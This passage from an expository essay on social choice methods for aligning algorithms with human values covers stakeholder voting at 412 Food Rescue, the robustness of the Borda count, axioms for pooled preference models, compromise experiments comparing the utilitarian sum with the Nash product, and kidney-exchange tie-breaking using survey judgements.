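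Fifteen participants then wrote their own rules, giving points to each feature and testing the result on a few new comparisons. This made some of them notice inconsistencies. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organizations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing rules that size shouldn't matter. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their fitted models.

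Each participant answered 50 new comparisons to test the models. A researcher then showed them both of their models as unlabelled graphs and went through every case where the models' predictions differed from each other or from the participant's answer. Ten participants chose the fitted model to represent them and five chose their own rules. For the 14 people with complete data in *WeBuildAI*, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of the new answers (range 56% to 94%), and the written rules predicted 78%.

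Not everyone chose a model based on accuracy alone. One man from a recipient organization chose his written rules, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a fitted model that predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case answers. An employee found that comparisons made her think about daily problems like travel time, while writing rules made her favour poor areas. She kept the fitted model because she thought it reflected what mattered in practice. Neither of her models obviously distorts the other, so the elicitation method partly decided which moral preference her vote would reflect.

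### How the models voted

When a donation comes in, each model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. The votes are weighted by stakeholder group. Participants proposed weights for the four groups, which averaged 46% for staff, 24% for recipient organizations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. Each group's weight is split among its members, so one employee has about as much influence as eight donors. Participants justified this by the staff's knowledge of the whole operation, but it also gives three people from the governing organization nearly half the voting weight.

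Lee and colleagues think it virtually impossible for participants to gain by misreporting their preferences, because each participant's model votes on many unpredictable donations. This argument is more convincing against elaborate schemes than against steady self-interest. A large pantry whose model always favours large recipients would benefit repeatedly, although it holds only about 3% of the votes.

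The program shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked recipients, with their Borda scores and each group's average ranking of them. The dispatcher makes the final choice. Nearly all participants wanted to keep a person in that role because a dispatcher may know things that the features leave out, such as which pantry makes peach pies.

### What changed

Lee and colleagues tested the voting by rerunning 1,760 donations from five months of 2018. The Gini index in the table measures inequality from 0, where every organization gets the same number of donations, to 100, where one gets them all.

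| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organizations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

So the expected conflict between need and distance didn't appear, at least compared with the dispatchers' earlier choices, perhaps partly because dispatchers tended to remember organizations they had used recently. A random choice among eligible recipients spread donations still more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but did not favour poorer areas. A single employee's model, applied consistently, might have done nearly as well, so the comparison doesn't show how much the voting contributed. It also doesn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new routes.

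In interviews, all participants said that the organization's openness to different stakeholders made them trust it and the algorithm more. Eight came to view the organization more favourably, some because they had found the decisions so hard to make. But one volunteer lost trust in it when she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, though she still thought the algorithm fair. An employee found that volunteers cared less about travel time than she had assumed. There was no comparison group, and the participants had volunteered for the study and were talking to the people who had built the system. One donor said he found the algorithm fair because he had come to trust the researchers.

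Lee and colleagues built the program into 412 Food Rescue's existing software but describe using it in the field as their next step. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) calls the system "implemented" but reports no donations that it allocated. The evidence that it improves allocation therefore comes from a simulation.

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), which cites *WeBuildAI* among other projects, objects more broadly that aggregating individual preferences is not enough for democratic governance of an algorithm. Stakeholders at 412 Food Rescue influenced the features and the voting weights, but they voted on who should receive each donation, not on whether an algorithm should rank recipients at all.

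### Voting with predicted votes

Kahng and colleagues call this approach virtual democracy, in which models of people vote in their place on each new decision. 412 Food Rescue has 23 voters and can take a few seconds over each decision, so it doesn't have to merge the models as the Moral Machine system did. The choice of voting rule therefore matters again.

The models will get some votes wrong. Kahng and colleagues therefore look for a rule that usually gives the same result on the predicted votes as it would on the true ones. They describe the errors with the Mallows model, in which the probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to

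$$\phi^{d}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of pairs the prediction puts in the wrong order, and $\phi$ is between 0 and 1. If $\phi$ is 0.5, each extra reversed pair halves the probability. Statisticians normally use this model for voters who all try to perceive one true ranking. Kahng and colleagues instead give each voter their own true ranking and treat the prediction as a noisy copy of it.

Suppose 55 voters rank three recipients A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. With $\phi$ at 0.5, a prediction gets two neighbours in a voter's ranking the right way round with probability 0.67, and the top and bottom options with probability 0.76. The expected results are:

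| | True votes | Predicted votes |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55 to 45 | 47 to 53 |
| A against C | 55 to 45 | 57 to 43 |
| B against C | 100 to 0 | 67 to 33 |
| Borda points for A, B and C | 110, 145, 45 | 104, 119, 76 |

On the true votes, A beats both rivals, so a rule that follows the majority on each pair ranks them A, B, C. On the predicted votes, the same rule will probably put B first. The Borda count ranks them B, A, C on both sets of votes.

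The majority changes because the 55 voters who prefer A to B rank them next to each other, where errors are common, while the 45 who prefer B rank A two places below it, where errors are rarer. The Borda count gives less weight to the preferences that are easiest to mispredict because it counts how many places apart the alternatives are, while the majority rule counts only which one is ahead. With 100 voters, B overtakes A under the majority rule about two times in three, while the Borda count keeps its order about seven times in eight. With 10,000 voters in the same proportions, both outcomes are nearly certain.

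Kahng and colleagues prove the general versions. If two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the probability that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. But for any $\phi$ strictly between 0 and 1 and any number of options from three up, they can construct votes in which errors will probably overturn large majorities. This problem affects every rule that returns the majority's ranking whenever the majority preferences form no cycle.

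A rule can be robust and still pick the wrong option. In the example, someone who thinks that A should win because most voters prefer it will not be reassured that the Borda count reliably picks B. The negative result also describes a worst case. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) compares rules on simulated elections in which voters' rankings vary around a shared one. The two most robust rules in those elections were the Borda count and Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat head to head, even though Kahng and colleagues' result covers Copeland's rule.

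The noise model also probably understates the effect of real prediction errors. It assumes that every voter's predictions are equally accurate, with $\phi$ chosen to match an accuracy of about 90%. In *WeBuildAI*, accuracy averaged 83% and varied widely between participants. A nearly random prediction gives every option about the same expected number of points, so people whose models fit badly lose influence under the Borda count. The noise model also treats errors as independent between voters. But the fitted models were all weighted sums, while participants' own rules often had steps, such as a fixed number of points for any drive under some limit. If many of the fitted models misjudge the same case in the same direction, adding voters won't cancel the error.

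### One model for everybody

A designer could skip the personal models, pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single weighted sum. Developers usually train language models on human preferences in a similar way, by fitting one scoring model to many people's comparisons. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested such fits against two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires the result to rank A above B if every voter prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires the result to agree with the majority on every pair if some weighted sum can do so. They prove that the pooled Bradley–Terry fit can violate both requirements, even when every pair is compared equally often.

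It is surprising that a fit could reverse a preference that everybody shares, but a small example with food recipients shows how. Suppose 60% of stakeholders always prefer the larger organization and 40% the smaller. When two organizations are the same size, everyone prefers the one in the poorer area. They compare three recipients:

| Recipient | Clients | Poverty rate |
|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 20% |
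| Q | 200 | 20% |
| R | 400 | 30% |

Every comparison splits 60 to 40 for the larger organization, however much larger it is. The best-fitting scores are therefore evenly spaced, at about 0 for P, 0.27 for Q and 0.54 for R. P and Q differ only in size, so 100 extra clients add 0.27 points. R has 200 more clients than Q, which should add 0.54, but its score is only 0.27 higher. To fit that score, the model subtracts 0.27 points for R's extra ten percentage points of poverty. As a result, when two organizations are the same size, the pooled model scores the one in the richer area higher, although every stakeholder would choose the other.

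The unanimous preference in this example concerns a new pair, but Ge and colleagues show that the reversal can happen even when the pair is in the data. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), their proof adds two nearly identical options, so ranking them the wrong way barely worsens the fit. The result holds for a broad class of convex loss functions (the formulas that penalize a model for disagreeing with voters), so switching to another standard one won't help.

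The problem comes from fitting one weighted sum to everyone's pooled answers. If each option could have any score, the pooled fit would follow the Borda count, which never reverses a unanimous preference. Averaging people's separately fitted weights, as the Moral Machine system does, also preserves unanimous preferences, because if every voter's weighted sum ranks A above B, so does the average. Pooling the answers before fitting loses the information that the 60% and the 40% agree about poverty.

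Ge and colleagues first tried fitting the weights to the majority's preference on each pair. This satisfies majority consistency, but they prove that any rule that uses only majority preferences and returns a weighted sum must sometimes violate Pareto optimality. Their alternative, Leximax Copeland subject to PO, considers only rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. For first place, it picks the option with the best head-to-head record among those that can come first in these rankings. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The rule satisfies both requirements, and it also guarantees that an option most voters rank first will win and that a winner cannot lose by rising in someone's ranking.

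Ge and colleagues' rule fits badly with virtual democracy because they assume that it receives people's actual rankings. If it received predicted ones, its reliance on head-to-head majorities would expose it to the kind of error that the Borda count withstands. A designer who wants one weighted sum and has only predicted votes must therefore decide whether respecting majorities matters more than tolerating errors. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that is easier to run than Ge and colleagues' rule and violates the two requirements less often than the pooled Bradley–Terry fit, on both synthetic and real data.

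### Keeping only what people share

The methods so far turn disagreement into a single ranking. Conitzer's slides, *Social Choice for Moral AI*, present virtual democracy as a continuation of the 2017 proposal to let models vote. That proposal also mentioned using only the values common to all. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (George and Ozaki, 2025) formalises this idea in logic.

Their stakeholders make statements such as "I prefer saving 1 adult and 4 children to saving 2 adults, 3 children and 3 dogs". A set of statements counts as a middle ground if it meets five conditions:

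- It is consistent and rules something out.
- If the stakeholders don't contradict one another, it is equivalent to everything they said.
- Each statement in it is compatible with every single statement by every stakeholder.
- Each statement in it follows from what at least one stakeholder said.
- No stronger set meets the other conditions.

Suppose a second person prefers the group with the dogs. They may still agree that, without any dogs, saving 1 adult and 4 children is at least as good as saving 2 adults and 3 children. This follows from the first person's statement, which makes sense only if children take priority over adults and dogs. It is also compatible with the second person's preference, since they may count humans first, find five in each group, and use the dogs to break the tie.

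Sometimes there is no middle ground between two stakeholders' views. If one says that a recipient who is both poor and nearby has no stronger claim than one who is only poor, then distance doesn't matter to that stakeholder. Poverty doesn't matter to the other if they say that the same recipient has no stronger claim than one who is only nearby. Any substantive conclusion that follows from one of these statements contradicts the other statement.

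There can also be several middle grounds, and one can favour one stakeholder over another. Suppose one person ranks feature $x$ above $y$ and $z$ above $w$, and another reverses both rankings. The statement "$x$ and $z$ together beat $y$ and $w$ together" follows from the first person's rankings. It is compatible with each of the second person's rankings separately, but not with both at once. It can therefore belong to one middle ground, while the opposite statement belongs to another. George and Ozaki acknowledge that a middle ground may conflict with a stakeholder's statements taken together, which is odd for something meant to be common ground.

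They also acknowledge that a middle ground may not be enough to make a decision. At 412 Food Rescue, every participant's model ranked recipients higher for greater poverty and worse access to food, but participants disagreed about organization size and about how to balance need against travel time. Their common ground would settle a choice between two recipients that differed only in poverty, but it would rarely pick one out of hundreds that differ in everything, and somebody has to receive the food that afternoon. A vote always produces an answer, though the Borda count uses only rankings and ignores the strength of preference that utility-based rules include. The shared statements could still serve as a check on the result. In the example with P, Q and R, comparing the pooled model with the one thing all the stakeholders agreed on would have exposed its mistake about poverty.

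## An experiment on compromise: adding utilities or multiplying them

Unlike the Borda count, some rules depend on how much each party would gain from each option. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to pick the best compromise in cases where two such rules select different options.

In one case, a local health department is considering three proposals. They would cut the cost of a medical visit for three equally large groups by these amounts in dollars:

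| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 101 | 101 | 1 | 203 | 10,201 | 1 |
| Y | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 | 51 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 51 | 53 | 51 | 1 |

The utilitarian sum adds the gains and picks X. The Nash product multiplies them and picks Y. The maximin rule, which the philosopher John Rawls defended, picks the proposal that is best for whoever gains least, which is also Y. If $u_a(c)$ is what group $a$ gains from proposal $c$, and $b_a$ is the group's share of the population, the rules choose the proposal that maximizes

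$$\sum_a b_a\,u_a(c), \qquad \prod_a u_a(c)^{b_a} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_a u_a(c).$$

All three belong to one family, with a parameter $\alpha$ for how strongly the rule dislikes inequality. For groups of equal size, each member of the family maximizes

$$W_\alpha(c) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_a u_a(c)^{1-\alpha}.$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, this is the sum. The formula is undefined when $\alpha$ is 1, but as $\alpha$ approaches 1, the ranking approaches that given by the sum of the logarithms of the gains, which is the same as the product's. As $\alpha$ grows further, the smallest gain counts for more, and the rule approaches maximin. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, X beats Y by 54.8 to 52.9. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, Y beats X by 42.8 to 42.2. The switch comes at about 0.47, so a rule can favour Y with much less inequality aversion than the product has.

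### Choosing between the proposals

Moore and colleagues generated their cases systematically, because philosophers who debate these rules tend to pick examples that suit their own side. In the "focused" set, every gain was 1, 51 or 101, and adding and multiplying gave different answers in 162 of 19,657 cases (0.8%). In the "random" set, a gain could be any whole number from 1 to 101, and the two rules gave different answers about 17% of the time. From each set, the researchers drew 18 cases where the rules gave different answers and, as a control, 16 where they gave the same answer.

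Each case came in four versions, about the cost of a visit, the days spent waiting for one, the minutes of travel or the years people would live. All four versions used the same numbers, so some participants considered proposals that would add 101 years to people's lives.

Some participants also saw charts. In the area chart, the total area of a proposal's bars equals the sum of the three groups' gains. In the volume chart, each proposal is a box whose sides are those gains, so its volume equals their product. For the focused set, 102 people saw each chart condition, and each person answered four cases. All were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had passed a chart-reading test. Only 646 of 3,239 people passed it.

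| Charts shown | Rules disagree: chose the product's proposal | Rules disagree: chose the sum's proposal | Rules disagree: chose the third proposal | Rules agree: chose their shared favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |

Random guessing would give 33% for each proposal. Participants chose the proposal with the highest sum about as rarely as the one that was best under neither rule, and without charts they chose it even less often than that one. The charts don't seem to have created the preference for the product, since support for the product was highest among people who saw only the area chart, which displays the sum. Without charts, though, when one proposal was best under both rules, participants often failed to choose it, so many of them probably found the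 bare numbers hard to compare. The random set showed the same preference for the product.

Moore and colleagues gave the same cases to five language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. When the rules disagreed in the focused set, GPT-4 chose the proposal with the highest product in 83% to 93% of its answers and never chose the one with the highest sum. When the rules agreed, it chose the proposal that was best under both only 40% to 65% of the time. It could usually identify the largest area or volume when asked directly, so poor arithmetic alone does not explain the failure.

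Moore and colleagues treat this as a sign that the models do not share people's intuitions. But people without charts chose the shared favourite 42% of the time, and GPT-4 without descriptions chose it 40% of the time. With the volume chart or its description, the figures were 64% and 65%. People and GPT-4 differed clearly only in the two conditions that included the area chart or its description, where people chose the shared favourite about three times in four and GPT-4 chose it 45% of the time. In the random set, GPT-4 also did better than chance in every condition when the rules agreed. All the models date from early 2024 or before, so the comparison is poor evidence about current ones.

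### How much inequality aversion?

The human answers are strong evidence against adding the amounts, but weaker evidence for the product in particular. With gains of only 1, 51 and 101, the sum and the product rank two proposals in strictly opposite orders only when one gives the three groups 101, 101 and 1 and the other gives each group 51. The equal split then ranks higher under every value of $\alpha$ above about 0.47, and also under maximin. The focused set can therefore show that people dislike inequality, but not that they dislike it exactly as strongly as the product penalises it.

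Moore and colleagues also report a strong preference for the product over maximin. Clear evidence for this has to come from the random set, where the two rules can favour different proposals. For example, gains of 25, 25 and 25 are better than gains of 90, 80 and 20 under maximin, but the second proposal has a much higher product. Earlier experiments they cite, by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues, likewise found that people would rather increase the total than help only the worst-off. People's intuitions seem to lie somewhere between the sum and maximin.

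Moore and colleagues also tested a modified sum, which subtracts a penalty for differences between groups. The penalty's weight ranges from 0, which ignores inequality, to 1, which ignores the total. Whenever this rule and the product led to different choices, participants favoured the product's. This held even at a weight of 1, so they weren't just looking for the most equal proposal. But at weights of 0.2 and 0.3 the two rules always led to the same choice, so a sum with a moderate penalty explains the participants' answers equally well.

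A utilitarian could also accept the participants' answers and still add utilities. The participants saw dollars, minutes and years, which are not the same as utility. If each extra dollar does a group less good than the last, someone who adds up the good done may well choose Y. As Moore and colleagues point out, choosing the largest product is equivalent to choosing the largest sum if the value of a gain grows with its logarithm. They present the result as support for contractualism, the view behind virtual bargaining, because the Nash product is a standard model of what bargainers would agree to. But the choices fit a utilitarian view with diminishing returns equally well. Moore and colleagues don't assume that participants multiplied the numbers in their heads, and they leave open how people reached their answers.

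The wording of the question may have favoured the product over the sum. A "compromise" normally gives everyone something, and the language models were also told in their task description that several parties might have to accept slightly worse outcomes to balance the group's desires. If people had been asked which proposal does the most good, more of them might have chosen X.

### Where to put zero

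The product depends on the starting point for measuring gains. Suppose that without an agreement, the price of a visit will rise by $30 for everyone. X then gives gains of 131, 131 and 31, and Y gives 81 to each group. The product is now larger for X (531,991 against 531,441), although patients will pay the same as before under either proposal. The sum is still larger for X, by 50.

In bargaining theory, the starting point is called the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. Moore and colleagues set it at 1 in one footnote and at 0 in another. If it is 1, group 3 gains nothing from X, and the product is 0. Options that leave anyone worse off than the disagreement point are normally excluded, which gives every party a veto. The experiment avoided this problem because its proposals benefited everyone, but many real decisions leave someone worse off.

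Wage negotiations have a natural disagreement point, such as a strike, but moral disagreements often lack one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, model a person unsure which moral theory is right as a group of theories that bargain with one another. They find no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. The disagreement point could be the worst available option for each theory, the result of picking one theory by lottery to decide, or the result of doing nothing, and the choice can change the verdict.

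The experiment offers only limited evidence about how to combine moral judgements, because its participants divided benefits that every group wanted, and nobody in the scenarios thought any proposal was wrong. Moore and colleagues nevertheless apply the rules to moral conflicts, using Value Kaleidoscope, a system that lists values for and against an act. In one example, Owen sends flowers to his friend's girlfriend in the friend's name, hoping to patch things up between them. Values such as honesty and loyalty replace the groups, and each option is scored from 1 to 2 on how well it satisfies each value. Adding the scores favours not sending the flowers, while multiplying them favours sending them. The scale starts at 1 because multiplying smaller numbers causes problems, which is no reason to think that 1 is the true zero point for honesty. The experiment did not test whether people would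 accept the result of multiplying in such a case.

It is also uncertain how often the choice of rule matters in practice. Moore and colleagues found that the two rules disagreed in 0.7% of the comparisons they built from the Moral Machine's country averages. For Value Kaleidoscope they report 15%, but the counts they give, 1,521 out of 98,694, come to 1.5%.

### The argument over the sum

The economist John Harsanyi defended adding utilities by imagining someone who must choose a rule without knowing whose place they will occupy. Rawls used the same thought experiment to defend maximin. Someone with an equal chance of belonging to each group has an expected gain of $67.67 from X and $51 from Y. If those dollars measured utility, a chooser who maximizes expected utility would take X. Rawls thought the chooser should guard against the worst position instead.

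The main objection to the sum is that a group with extreme stakes can dominate it. If a proposal gave one group 1,000 and the other two 1 each, the sum would rank it above 51 for everyone, by 1,002 to 153. The product would rank it higher only if the favoured group gained more than 132,651. Moore and colleagues call this weakness fanaticism. It is especially troubling when groups report their own stakes, because a group can gain influence over the sum by multiplying all its figures by ten. Under the product, this would raise every option's score by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. The product therefore works without the common unit of utility that the sum needs, but it requires a zero for each party, which the sum does not.

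A defender of the sum can answer that some groups have far more at stake, and that the product gives up large benefits to protect small ones. Moore and colleagues cite a similar objection from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, that the product is too conservative. One of their examples shows how the product hedges. Option A is worth 1 under the first moral theory and 0 under the second, option B is worth 0.7 under both, and option C is worth 0 under the first and 1 under the second. Someone who is 90% confident in the first theory would choose A under a sum weighted by confidence, since 0.9 is more than 0.7. If lotteries are allowed, maximizing the weighted product means choosing A with probability two-thirds and B with probability one-third, which has some expected value under the second theory.

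In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred the weighted sum. In the published version, they leave open which approach is better. Either way, the objection is weaker when the parties are people, because a group of patients may be harmed if it gets nothing, while nobody is harmed when a false moral theory gets nothing.

### What the rules need to know about people

Participants in the experiment knew exactly what each group would gain. A system that learns from pairwise comparisons has to infer these gains, and it needs less information to maximize the sum of utilities than to apply the alternatives. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study people whose utility is a weighted sum of features. They prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the largest total utility, given enough people and a free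 choice of what to compare. The comparisons reveal the average of everyone's weights, which is all that's needed to maximize the sum. The proof assumes that everyone's weights have the same overall size, because a comparison doesn't show whether one person cares more than another.

One comparison per person does not reveal how much people's utilities vary around the average. Suppose half the people in one town want longer evening hours at the clinic, half want shorter ones, and nobody cares about online booking. A second town is split the same way over online booking, and nobody there cares about evening hours. Longer evening hours have the same average utility in both towns, but people disagree about them only in the first. Every comparison splits both towns evenly, so the answers do not show this difference.

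Asking each person two questions solves the problem. Researchers could ask each resident about two plans with longer evening hours, one with slightly more online booking and one with slightly less. In the first town, everyone accepts both plans or rejects both, while in the second, everyone accepts one and rejects the other. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough, in principle, to recover the whole distribution of weights. A single comparison is also enough if people say whether their preference is strong. With this information, a designer can choose the option with the highest average utility after subtracting a penalty for the spread.

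The Nash product requires more information, because it depends on the average logarithm of utility. Ge and colleagues approximate this from the averages of utility, utility squared and higher powers. If utilities range from 1 to 101, as in the experiment, their bound on the error is about 2.0 with the first two powers and 0.11 with the first ten. Proposals X and Y differ by 0.86 in average logarithm, so the first two powers may not be enough to tell which is better. Estimating the averages of ten powers from two comparisons per person could require an enormous number of people. With eight features, the upper bound on the number needed is above $10^{30}$, though far fewer might be enough.

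A similar limit applies without any features. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) compares a population in which all six rankings of options a, b and c are equally common with one in which half rank them a, b, c and half c, b, a. In both populations, people are evenly divided on every pair of options. But in the second, b is everyone's second choice and a natural compromise, while a and c are each ranked first by half and last by the other half. Measuring how much an option's rank varies requires information about three options at a time.

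*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that when people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons give only an approximation, even of the sum of utilities. It suggests also using response times as a clue to how strongly people feel. An easier step is to record who gave which answer. People who collect comparisons to train language models typically don't do this.

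## Kidney exchange: putting survey judgements into a matching algorithm

In a kidney exchange, two patients with willing but incompatible donors can swap donors if each donor's kidney suits the other patient. Three patients can also swap in a circle, with each donor giving to the next patient. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) built survey respondents' moral judgements into a program that arranges these swaps, then simulated the effect on patients.

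### Several equally good matchings

The program represents each patient-donor pair as a point in a graph and draws an arrow from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give to the second pair's patient. A swap is a closed loop of arrows. Exchanges typically limit loops to two, three or four pairs, because the operations normally have to happen simultaneously so that no donor backs out once their own patient has a kidney. A donor with no particular patient in mind can also start a chain, in which each patient's donor gives to the next patient.

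A matching is a set of loops and chains that uses no pair twice. If loops of three are allowed, no known method finds the largest matching quickly in every case. Exchanges therefore use integer programming, a general technique for optimizing many yes-or-no decisions at once.

The largest matching is often not unique. In this invented pool, blood type is the only obstacle and swaps can involve only two pairs:

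| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type | Donor can give to the patients in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | Pairs 3, 4 and 5 |
| 2 | A | B | Pairs 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3 | B | A | Pairs 1 and 2 |
| 4 | B | A | Pairs 1 and 2 |
| 5 | B | A | Pairs 1 and 2 |

At most four patients can get a kidney, with pairs 1 and 2 each swapping with a different one of the other three. There are six ways to arrange this, and each leaves out pair 3, 4 or 5. A program that only counts transplants scores all six equally. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) points out that the quirks of the software then determine who misses out.

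### From survey answers to eight scores

To find out which features should break such ties, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine a country writing a new policy for its kidney waiting list. Each person named four features that the policy "morally ought" to take into account and four that it ought not. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories. They dropped features that the US system already used, such as medical compatibility, and any category that more people rejected than endorsed.

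| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health affected by behaviour, such as diet or drug use | 53 | 5 |
| Other health problems unrelated to kidney disease | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future (length and quality of life) | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

These numbers reflect what came to mind for respondents, which may differ from what they would accept if asked directly. Freedman and colleagues say that 30 respondents might have endorsed using criminal records if the survey had mentioned them. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count.

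The researchers kept the top three categories and gave each two possible values, which made eight patient profiles. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. A new group of 289 Mechanical Turk workers saw all 28 pairs of profiles and chose which patient in each pair, both on a waiting list, should get the only available kidney. The survey took seven minutes on average, so respondents spent at most about 15 seconds on a typical pair.

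Freedman and colleagues pooled the 8,092 answers and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to them. They wrote its scores in multiplicative form, with $p = e^u$, so that the probability of choosing A over B is $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
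| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The model predicts that a respondent would choose the first patient over the second with probability 1/1.236, or 81%. Age had the largest effect, followed by drinking and then cancer.

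A second version of the model used a weighted sum of the three features, so that each drawback multiplies a patient's score by a fixed factor. The published table seems to list this version's scores against the wrong profiles, because the score for a young heavy drinker with cancer isn't the product of the scores for heavy drinking and cancer alone. Reordering the scores to match the survey answers gives factors of about 0.09 for being 70, 0.13 for heavy drinking and 0.29 for cancer. All eight scores are then within 30% of those in the table above, a small difference given that the scores range from 1 to 0.003. A weighted sum therefore describes the pooled answers well, at least for these three features.

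### Breaking ties without losing transplants

Nobody in the survey chose between, say, two patients with one profile and three with another. Freedman and colleagues therefore thought it inappropriate to let the scores reduce the number of transplants. Their program first gives every patient the same weight and finds the largest number who can get a kidney, $Q$. It then solves the problem again with the survey scores:

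$$\max \sum_c x_c \sum_{v \in c} w_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_c |c|\,x_c \ge Q.$$

Here $x_c$ is 1 if loop $c$ goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't, $|c|$ is the number of pairs in the loop, and $w_v$ is the score of patient $v$. As before, no pair can be in two loops.

In the five-pair example, $Q$ is 4. Suppose patient 3 is a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank (0.070), patient 4 is a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily (0.103), and patient 5 is a 30-year-old who rarely drank and has cancer in remission (0.236). The program leaves out patient 3. If another pair like 1 and 2 joined the pool, all six patients would get a kidney and the scores would make no difference.

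The researchers ran 20 simulations of an exchange, each covering five years. Pairs arrived and left daily, the program ran every day, and each proposed match had a 50% chance of going ahead, since real matches often fall through. About 61.7% of pairs found a match whether or not the program used the scores. The rate was about 62% for every profile without the scores, but when the program used them, it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one.

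Almost all of this difference came from "underdemanded" pairs, in which the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both. Type O patients can receive only from type O donors, and type AB donors can give only to type AB patients, so these pairs have few chances of a match. A pair that loses one tie stays in the pool and can lose the next to a newcomer with a higher score. Pairs with blood types that are easier to match did about equally well under both programs.

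Freedman and colleagues got nearly the same matches when they replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. When patients compete for one place, as in the example, only the order of the scores counts. Their size can matter when a tie involves several patients at once. Suppose one matching treats a patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile, while another treats two with the second-best. The first matching wins by 1.003 to 0.473 under the original scores, but the second wins by 1.998 to 1.993 under the evenly spaced weights. The simulations suggest that such cases have little effect overall. This is reassuring, because a score four times as high doesn't mean that saving the patient is four times as important.

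### When one score stands for everyone

A fixed order gives no weight to people who disagree with it. The scores imply that about 9% of respondents would choose a healthy young heavy drinker over a healthy young patient who rarely drank, yet the program always favours the second patient in a straight tie. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, used the same survey answers to model this disagreement. In that model, a patient with features $x$ has utility

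$$U = x \cdot \beta + \epsilon, \qquad \beta \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \Sigma).$$

The weights $\beta$ vary from person to person, and $\epsilon$ is random error. The model is similar to the hierarchical one for Moral Machine visitors. It uses each respondent's 28 answers together, which helps separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person.

When a new pair joins the exchange, the program draws a set of weights from this distribution and uses it to score the patients that the pair's donor could give to. The weights usually favour the popular profiles but sometimes reflect a minority view. They don't represent the donor's own views. The method resembles a random dictatorship, except that it draws from a fitted distribution of preferences instead of picking a real person.

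Freedman ran 50 five-year simulations of each program and recorded the rank of each recipient's profile, from 1 (best) to 8, under the weights drawn for that donation.

| Program | Median of the average ranks |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4.06 |
| One score per profile | 3.66 |
| Weights drawn for each pair | 3.24 |

All three programs matched about 62% of patients. The single-score program almost always matched patients who had the top profile. The program that drew weights for each pair matched the different profiles at rates between those of the other two programs.

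The ranks are weak evidence that this method satisfies people better, because they come from the same drawn weights that the third program is designed to satisfy. A fairer test would use respondents whose answers had not helped to fit the model. The match rates are more informative because they show that an exchange can reduce the penalty for having an unpopular profile without reducing the number of transplants.

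Another way to soften it is to hold a lottery that ignores the profiles, which requires no judgement about patients' drinking. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* proposes choosing at random among the largest matchings, with probabilities set so that the patient least likely to get a kidney has as high a chance as possible. In the five-pair example, patients 3, 4 and 5 would each have a two-thirds chance. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) instead balances the chances of selection within protected groups, among patients whose antibodies make them similarly hard to match.

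### Which features people think should count

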